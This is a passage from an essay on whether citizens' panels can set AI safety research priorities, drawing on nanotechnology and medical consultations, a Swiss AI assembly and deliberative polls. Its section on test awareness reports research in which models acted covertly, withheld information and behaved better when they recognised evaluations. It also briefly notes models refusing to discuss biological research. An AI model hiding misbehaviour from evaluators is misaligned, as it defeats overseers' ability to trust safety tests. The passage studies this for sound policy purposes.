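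The council wanted to narrow the programme to one or two areas. Academics, clinicians and companies helped identify six candidates, and a consultancy then held two workshops each in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an account by an adviser to Britain's research councils, reports 22 lay participants per workshop. If the same people attended both workshops in each city, about 88 took part. The participants read material that an expert committee had approved, and scientists, social scientists and council staff joined the discussions.

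*Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Jones, 2008) reports that participants ranked prevention and early diagnosis of disease first, and better ways of delivering drugs to the right part of the body second. They were less keen on surfaces that kill germs, materials that help the body to regenerate, and the discovery of new drugs. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", devices that diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically.

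The participants wanted technology that gave people more control over their own health. Early diagnosis would give them time to change how they lived, whereas a theranostic device would make decisions for them. Jones told Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics. Participants were also lukewarm about drug discovery because they thought it would benefit drug companies.

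About a dozen expert advisers made the final recommendation, choosing the public's two favourite areas. The council announced the call for proposals in June, a few months after the workshops. Corbyn's headline suggested that the public had stopped a line of research. Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, objected in a letter that the council still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit. The dialogue had helped decide the subject of one call, along with advice from researchers and likely users of the research.

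It is hard to know what the advisers would have recommended without the workshops, because clinicians and companies may also have favoured early diagnosis and drug delivery. But the scientists' enthusiasm for theranostics suggests that the public made some difference, and Jones said the consultation had given the council something non-obvious to think about. He was on the dialogue's steering committee, so he may have been inclined to judge it favourably.

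*Public Dialogue Review* (Doubleday and Teubner, 2012) compared this exercise with five others that British research councils had commissioned. Council staff told evaluators that the ranking was useful, but the participants' reasons for it were more valuable. This is understandable, because the ranking covers only six options, while a concern about control can be applied to proposals nobody had thought of in 2008. The council planned to tell applicants and reviewers about participants' concerns, so that these could influence individual projects too.

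Doubleday and Teubner warn that lay people are not experts in the trade-offs of dividing money among many areas of research. In an exercise on environmental change, some participants found it too hard to rank types of research on adaptation. The nanotechnology workshops may have gone better partly because they had only six options, each with a recognisable medical purpose.

Participants in the nanotechnology dialogue also preferred research with short- or medium-term benefits to riskier work with distant ones. Kitcher predicted that an uninformed public would have this preference, but these participants had read briefing material and questioned experts, so informing people does not necessarily remove it. More encouragingly, participants in a dialogue on stem cells came to value basic research more during the workshops.

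Despite the uncertainty about nanotechnology, people did not want to halt it. They accepted that new technologies carry risks and worried that too much caution would make the field stagnate. However, the council had asked them which benefits to pursue, and someone can want earlier diagnosis of cancer without estimating how likely nanoparticles are to be toxic. An AI safety panel would have to compare dangers, so it would find it much harder to set their probabilities aside.

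### What people know from experience

The usual argument for consulting patients is that living with an illness teaches them things that researchers do not know. Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*, say this experience enables patients to identify priorities for health services research. *It’s not evidence, it’s insight*, a study of how Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence appraises treatments, gives an example. Trials of psoriasis treatments often measure how much of the affected skin has cleared, but patients said they cared about whether the psoriasis was visible. A treatment that cleared someone's back but not their face could do well in such a trial and still disappoint them.

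Experience of an illness is a less reliable guide to its causes or to which laboratory work might lead to a cure. One partnership leader told Staley and colleagues that some questions in basic science would never come up in a partnership, though they could be "key to scientific and medical progress". None of the charities in that study had decided to fund only the partnerships' priorities, which seems sensible.

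Living with one illness also does not show people how it compares with another. Each of the alliance's partnerships ranks questions within its own area, so asthma patients are not asked how much money diabetes should get. Crocker and colleagues combined 515 priorities from 51 partnerships to find shared themes, but they did not rank the conditions. Choosing among AI risks mostly requires comparing different areas, so even very successful partnerships would leave much of that choice open.

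The argument from experience works reasonably well within particular AI risks, though. Victims of voice-cloning fraud know what convinced them that the caller was genuine, and whether their bank helped afterwards. Many victims are too embarrassed to report the crime, so a partnership that protected their anonymity might learn of methods missing from official records. It could include bank staff who investigate fraud, much as medical partnerships include clinicians.

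People also have experience of overreliance and job loss, but this experience is harder to interpret. The participant in the 2023 survey who compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation had noticed a change in herself, but other people may not realise how much a chatbot has influenced their thinking, and their teachers or colleagues might notice it first. Someone who has lost a job knows how the loss affected their income and family, but may not know whether AI was the cause or the employer would have cut the job anyway.

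Nobody has experienced a catastrophe caused by AI. If funders set priorities by people's experience alone, they would spend nothing on preventing one, however likely it was. Researchers studying medical treatments can wait until there are patients to consult, but research that begins after an AI catastrophe might come too late to help.

Specialists have no experience of such a catastrophe either, so they are no better placed than anyone else to judge how bad it would be compared with many smaller harms. Lay people lack the first-hand knowledge that patients have of their illness, so their claim to be heard on this question has to rest on what they stand to lose and on the fact that the judgement is partly about values.

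The nanotechnology dialogue is a closer precedent here than the medical partnerships, but it still depended partly on experience. Although the participants had no experience of theranostic devices, they had presumably been ill or looked after somebody who was, which gave them a basis for considering whether they wanted a machine to control their treatment. People asked about loss of control over AI could draw on experience of automated decisions that nobody would explain to them, but the comparison might mislead them because a refused loan is a very different problem from a system that resists being switched off.

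### What an AI safety funder could borrow

The alliance's check for questions that researchers have already answered would be useful for AI risks, with some changes. Reviews up to three years old would often be out of date, because AI models improve quickly. Many AI risks may have no systematic review, in which case nearly every question about them would count as unanswered. A funder could instead ask specialists for a short, dated statement of what is known about each question, and let researchers who disagree add their objections.

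The funder should also identify problems that mainly need action rather than research. The children's top priority included better food, internet access, toys and more open visiting. A hospital could provide most of these without waiting for a study, although research might show which changes helped most. Tools against abusive deepfakes are similar, since the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes companies' failure to adopt them as a bigger obstacle than gaps in the science. A panel should be able to pass such concerns to a regulator or company, so that they stay on record without taking up research money.

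Agreeing on the output in advance also helps. Every partnership ends with a list of questions, so Tatum and Bish and colleagues could check which ones later received money. The research council's participants knew they were helping to choose among six areas. Jones says that earlier public exercises on nanotechnology were so broad that some people found the recommendations disappointingly generic. But an AI safety funder would need a different output from either of these, because a ranked list doesn't show how to divide a budget. The funder could ask panel members to allocate 100 points among a few risks and to explain the largest differences.

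Lay people did not make the final decision in either the medical partnerships or the nanotechnology dialogue. But the research council had a budget, a short list of options and a funding call to write within months, whereas OpenAI had promised only to attend, consider and respond. Doubleday and Teubner found that the relevant decision-makers had taken some part in every one of the councils' dialogues that had a positive effect. They also report that participants generally did not expect to make decisions directly, though they wanted the process to be more open.

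An AI safety funder could therefore set aside money before the panel meets, send the staff who will spend it to the sessions, and promise to publish its reasons if it departs from the panel's priorities. Such a panel need not be expensive. The most expensive dialogue in Doubleday and Teubner's review, on synthetic biology, had a budget of £334,000, equivalent to about 2% of the £15 million nanotechnology programme.

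## Whether briefed citizens can judge technically obscure risks

A panel dividing an AI safety budget would have to weigh familiar dangers against technically obscure risks, whose likelihood or mechanism nobody can assess without specialist knowledge. In November 2025, a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland came fairly close to doing this when the organisers let its 40 members choose which problems to take up.

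### What the Swiss assembly asked for

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. A questionnaire about AI drew 734 responses, and 177 of those respondents were willing to attend all four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who roughly resembled the region's population in age, sex, education and politics. The weighting lowered the share of people with degrees from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the assembly. It could not correct for whatever led nine in ten people not to reply, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off.

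On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it uses, and what Switzerland was doing in the field. Two members of the national parliament then talked about regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology-policy association, spoke the next day. The report does not describe any of these speakers as a specialist in AI safety or list loss of control among the briefing topics.

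The members grouped their concerns into eight clusters, reduced these to five issues, and spent the last day drafting and voting on proposals. The report gives a total of 20 proposals, though its English translation lists only 19. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

The members wanted more research on the technological, social and ethical aspects of AI. They also wanted lasting funding for AI research and development, and gave EPFL, other Swiss universities and Apertus, a Swiss language model, as examples. They did not say which risks researchers should study, and some of the money would presumably go into building AI rather than making it safe.

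None of the 40 members' proposals dealt with catastrophic risk. The table compares the worries of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire with what the members later proposed.

| Worry | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for human work |
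| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection, and an audit body |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Nothing specific |
| Job losses | 59% | Four proposals on work |
| Biased decisions | 50% | Nothing specific |

More people worried about uncontrollable AI than about jobs, yet jobs became one of the five issues and uncontrollable AI did not. The members still asked in their preamble for limits on how far AI systems may decide things by themselves, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". This seems to reflect a wish for people to keep making their own decisions more than a fear of systems escaping supervision.

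The report does not explain the omission. The members may have considered a catastrophe and thought it unlikely, or nobody may have raised it. They also had to address their proposals to Swiss society and politicians, which favours problems a small country can do something about.

### What people learn in a weekend

The Swiss organisers did not publish a test of what their members had learned. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab published one for a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, which it ran with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States joined small online groups and sessions with experts over a weekend. They answered the same five factual questions before and after, and their briefing materials contained all the answers.

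| Country | Average correct, before | Average correct, after | Knew how chatbots work, before | Knew how chatbots work, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% | 38% | 37% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% | 44% | 49% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% | 41% | 47% |
| United States | 41% | 50% | 30% | 37% |

Averages calculated from the published scores show that people learned most about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce. In Germany, the share who knew what the word meant rose from 40% to 60%. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single right answer, scores rose as fewer people chose "don't know", so participants seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than they corrected mistakes.

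These are real gains for two days' work, but they were small and participants knew little to begin with. After the event, most participants in every country still could not pick out an accurate definition of how a chatbot works. The event was designed to cover 38 policy proposals rather than to teach machine learning, so a longer briefing on a single risk might do better. But a funder should not expect a weekend to prepare lay people to judge technical evidence.

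The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in all four countries, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, similarly found in a controlled experiment that people who had learned about particular uses of AI in official decisions became more willing to support those uses.

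One explanation is that people fear AI less once they understand it, and another is that the people who explain AI tend to like it. A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not that their new opinions are better founded. In the Meta poll, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, so participants did not simply become less critical.

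There is some evidence that giving reasons helps to move opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of deliberative polls, found that the support people expressed during discussion predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, and that the link was stronger when speakers justified what they said. Novel arguments had no such advantage, which suggests that members do not gain influence merely by raising a risk that nobody else has heard of.

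None of these exercises covered which AI risks researchers should study, and neither did two more Stanford polls in late 2025. One, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The other, conducted for Meta, Microsoft and four other companies and covered in the lab's *People Shaping AI*, surveyed 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they were more open to it if the user had to give final approval. A research funder could use conditional answers like this one, because people can say what they would accept if certain facts held without having to know whether those facts hold.

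### A test that the model recognises

One obscure risk illustrates the difficulty. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, the results are misleading. This problem made Apollo Research's evaluation of a Claude model unreliable.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as withholding information from the people they were working for. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. In one experimental training run, the rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

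A hypothetical example shows why that rise could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 9.8% of the time, close to the true rate. If it recognises 20.6%, they will see 7.9%, and if it recognises 90%, they will see 1%, although the model is just as dangerous as before.

Most people could understand in ten minutes that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, but they could not judge from that explanation alone how serious the problem is in practice. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test without changing its behaviour, and judging how often either happens takes experience with such models.

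The decision to fund research on test awareness has five parts, which call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Part | Question about test awareness | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would it be to release a dangerous model because it had passed its tests? | Specialists describe what could happen, and the panel judges how bad that is |
| Likelihood | How often do models recognise tests, and how much worse do they behave at other times? | Specialists |
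| Tractability | Could researchers build tests that models do not recognise? | Specialists |
| Whose losses count | Do foreigners and future generations count as much as the taxpayers who fund the work? | The panel |
| Acceptable risk | How reliable must a safety test be before a company may rely on it? | The panel, once it knows what greater reliability would cost |

The severity of test awareness is hard to judge because it does harm only indirectly, by weakening the evidence about other dangers, from help with weapons to loss of control. A panel that ranked it against harms such as fraud and unemployment would probably put it last, because it would look like a technicality. The organisers would do better to ask members how much they care about being able to trust safety tests in general.

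A briefer would need a comparison to explain how an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, and the choice of comparison could decide what citizens conclude. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during the test. That example makes the mechanism clear but also suggests deliberate fraud. A driver who slows down for a speed camera illustrates the same mechanism and sounds almost harmless. Neither comparison is false, and a lay person has no obvious way of knowing which is more accurate.

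Panel members, like specialists, can also confuse how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be. A member who finds a scenario far-fetched may call it mild when she means that it won't happen. Organisers can reduce this confusion by asking her to suppose that it has happened and then compare it with other losses.

### The case against asking a panel

A sceptic could accept this division of the question and still doubt that real panels would keep to it. Members have to rely on others for estimates of each risk's likelihood and tractability, and they can't check those estimates. The Swiss members heard the same EPFL professor on both days of briefing, then asked the state for lasting research funding and put EPFL first among their examples. The request may be sensible, and 57% of those surveyed before the assembly already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, far more than trusted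 technology companies. But none of the speakers EPFL AI Center names had an evident reason to argue that the money would do more good elsewhere.

The members might not notice a slanted briefing. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they felt fairly treated, but they had no rival briefing to compare it with. Discussion can also change many people's opinions. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53% of participants in a workshop held by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. Different speakers might have shifted those opinions the other way.

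Vivid harms also tend to crowd out abstract ones. Most people know someone who could lose a job or fall for a scam. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a proposal for an assembly posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, predicts that AI safety would not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. The Swiss result fits this prediction.

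The post also imagines a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s that called air pollution important and climate change a problem for the long term. Politicians could have cited that verdict for decades. An expert committee can make the same mistake, but people would find it easier to overrule a committee than an assembly that had spoken for the world.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies only if voters judge independently, and forty people briefed by the same professor will tend to make the same mistakes. If the professor leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems, pooling their votes will not correct the omission.

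This objection is nearly decisive against a panel that estimates probabilities. It is much weaker against one that decides whether foreigners count as much as taxpayers, because no expert could give the members the right answer to that question.

### Judging the experts instead of the evidence

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks lay people can do more to assess experts than this allows. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she accepts that they cannot evaluate most scientific evidence. But, like Irzık and Kurtulmus, she thinks they can judge experts by their qualifications, standing, honesty, interests and response to criticism. They can also check how far the qualified and honest experts agree. Her main example is global warming, on which she argues that anyone who can search the internet could work out whom to believe.

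Her method would work fairly well for the basic claim that models sometimes recognise tests. Apollo Research has the relevant expertise. OpenAI has a commercial interest, but the finding casts doubt on tests of its own models, so it had little to gain by inventing it. The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include rivals of OpenAI, reports the same problem. A panel could reach this conclusion in an afternoon without reading any of a model's reasoning.

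The method works less well for the likelihood of a catastrophe, because qualified and honest experts disagree about it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

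| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |

The participants had months to argue and were offered money for writing persuasively, but they still did not converge. If they could not settle the matter, a panel of lay people will not settle it over two weekends.

AI researchers also disagree among themselves. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or higher.

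Track records, one of Anderson's better clues, do not show which camp to trust either. The institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The specialists were closer, but the institute found little sign that people who predicted well in the short term were more or less worried about extinction. All these estimates are also getting old, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared and the researchers answered their survey in 2023.

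So a panel can learn from Anderson's method that the disagreement is genuine, but not who is right. That is enough to rule out a briefing that presents one camp's number as the view of science, and it lets the members decide what to do when experts differ. Someone who wants to prepare for the worst credible estimate and someone who prefers to act on the average may agree about every fact but differ in how much risk they will accept, and a panel is as qualified to judge that as anybody.

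The size of a disagreement can also be a poor guide to its effect on the budget. In the invented two-risk budget, the fair-share principle would give the catastrophe more than 99% of the money at a probability of either 2.1% or 12%, so a dispute between the groups holding those estimates would hardly matter. The split would change enormously if the true chance were one in 100,000, so organisers should make sure that the panel hears from someone who holds that view, if a serious proponent exists.

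Expert disagreement also weakens the case for leaving the choice to specialists. The estimated probability of a risk depends largely on which specialists are consulted, so a funder that consults only one camp has the same problem as an assembly briefed by only one professor.

People also worry about abstract dangers, which partly answers the concern that they will focus on vivid harms. The Americans who ranked AI risks for OpenAI without a briefing placed advanced AI third among the specific risks, and 63% of the Swiss respondents were worried about uncontrollable AI. The subject disappeared somewhere between the questionnaire and the final vote. Organisers could prevent this by giving the panel a fixed list of risks and requiring it to discuss each one.

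But whoever writes the list then has more influence over the result, which is the sceptic's complaint about framing. The organisers could measure that influence by running two panels on the same budget, with briefings written by people who disagree about AI risk. If both panels gave similar answers on the value questions, the briefing probably mattered little. If their answers differed widely, the funder would know not to rely on either. A second panel would double the cost, but the dialogues that British research councils paid for were cheap compared with the programmes they advised on.

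### Which jobs to give an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue divides AI governance into four tasks and asks which suit an assembly.

- Saying what a society values, and how much risk it will bear for those values, suits an assembly very well. Members have time to think, and the job does not require them to diagnose a technical fault.
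- Finding out what went wrong in a technical incident does not suit one. It has to happen quickly, it requires specialist knowledge, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous.
- Choosing a response to an emergency is also too urgent, but an assembly could decide in advance what officials may and may not do in one.
- Reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately does suit an assembly, because members can compare what officials did with norms that they or others had set.

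Setting a research agenda is not on the list and does not fit neatly under any of the four headings. It includes the first task, since someone has to say which losses matter most, but it also requires forecasts, which are closer to the second. Xiyue's model for the first task is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members started from a long-term target for cutting emissions and worked out how to meet it fairly. AI safety has no agreed target of that kind, so an assembly on AI would have to form its values while the experts were still arguing about the size of the problem.

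The fourth task may be the most useful for a funder. Suppose a panel says that safety tests must be far more reliable before companies depend on them, and the funder promises to act. A year later the same members could come back and ask how much went to research on test awareness, and why. They could see that the funder had spent nothing without understanding the experiments. Researchers did this kind of checking in the follow-up studies of medical priorities, but only years later, and the patients who had set the priorities had no power to summon anyone for questioning.

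In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly on how fast AI companies should develop more powerful systems. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's former digital minister. They want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and governments. Landemore and two co-authors had already argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

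Landemore and Tang compare AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, to hunters in a problem from game theory. The hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay. In their view, the companies and governments would all be better off developing AI slowly enough to make it safe, but each fears that the others will race ahead. To trust one another, they need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but they would not reassure a rival if the companies hired them and defined the thresholds they used.

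The pace of development is a question about what to build, so the assembly would not be setting a research agenda, but it would still depend on one. Even evaluators with full access to a company's systems could wrongly report that a model was safe if it behaved well only because it had detected their tests. A trustworthy assembly that relied on such reports would be relying on unreliable evidence. Anyone who wants Landemore's assembly to work therefore has a reason to want research on test awareness first.

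The other difficulty is time. In an earlier Noema essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wrote that a global in-person process would be the right move if there were a few years to reduce the risks, but that there might not be. Global assemblies take a while to build. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent one was already being set up, but that it would begin with climate change.

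A panel on research priorities has an easier task, because it can serve one funder in one country and its judgements about whose losses count would not go out of date whenever a company released a new model.

### Letting AI help

AI might make deliberation faster and open it to more people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates in the United States redesigned the rule for allocating donated kidneys. The new rule weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patients praised it, but the process took 20 years.

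Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner. The members criticise it, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms. In experiments, people endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

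In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate safety policies on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed on a text at the first opportunity every time, and the people they represented were readily satisfied. The Singapore Consensus similarly reached agreement by not ranking anything. Statements that everyone can endorse are little help in setting a budget, so Anthis and colleagues switched to a task with trade-offs, in which a group had to divide 100% of an AI safety budget among four priorities.

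They then asked 746 real people to try this in three ways. People could join the discussion themselves, let an AI agent interview them and argue for them, or give their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred taking part themselves. Having an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But those who took part directly were talking to four AI agents playing other people. The priorities also all belonged to one topic, such as four ways of protecting privacy, so nobody had to weigh fraud against loss of control.

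In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, the researchers also measured how close each budget came to what a represented person wanted. If someone wants a 40-30-20-10 split and the group settles on four equal shares, the two budgets share 80% of the spending, so the score is 80. People scored higher if they told their agent to write long messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Scores were also higher for agents that spoke later and for those built on Claude rather than on four rival models. A citizen's influence over the research budget would thus depend partly on which company's model represented her.

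Replacing citizens with AI simulations works badly. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compared AI-simulated respondents with real Americans and found an average difference of 12 percentage points, with larger errors for Republicans and Black adults. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, a technical subject about as difficult as AI risk. Even agents built from real participants' survey records failed to match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

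AI may be safer as an aid to people's own thinking. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before a group discussion. They changed their views more during this preparation than people who prepared without the AI. By the end of the discussion, the direction and size of the overall change did not differ between the two conditions, so the AI does not seem to have steered people. It could still have pushed some people one way and others the opposite way, since those effects could cancel out in the average.

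All these tools have a circularity problem when the subject is AI risk. A panel that asks a language model to summarise the evidence on test awareness relies on the kind of system whose honesty under observation is in question. The company that trained the model may also have a stake in the answer. Distortion can also be unintended. Anthis and colleagues lost 53 of their 6,000 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research. The refusals were presumably a safety measure, but they would prevent a panel on AI risks from discussing one of those risks.

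The circularity is only partial, and panels already face a similar one because the researchers who brief them also stand to gain from the budget. Members can ask a researcher about her funding and whether her rivals agree with her. Questioning a model about its training is harder, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of language models conflicts with democratic norms of transparency. Using models from several companies would help against one company's bias, but not against a fault that all the models share.

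AI assistance could also change who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI helped to run and expected it to be worse. This "AI penalty" was smaller among those who already liked AI. An AI-assisted panel on AI risks might therefore attract too few of the people most worried about those risks.

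A funder could limit AI to tasks that panel members can check on the spot, such as translating or summarising what they have just said, and have named people with declared interests brief them on how likely the risks are. It could also ask a second panel to divide the same budget without any AI. If the two panels allocated very different shares to research on test awareness, the funder should find out what the AI told the first panel before spending the money.
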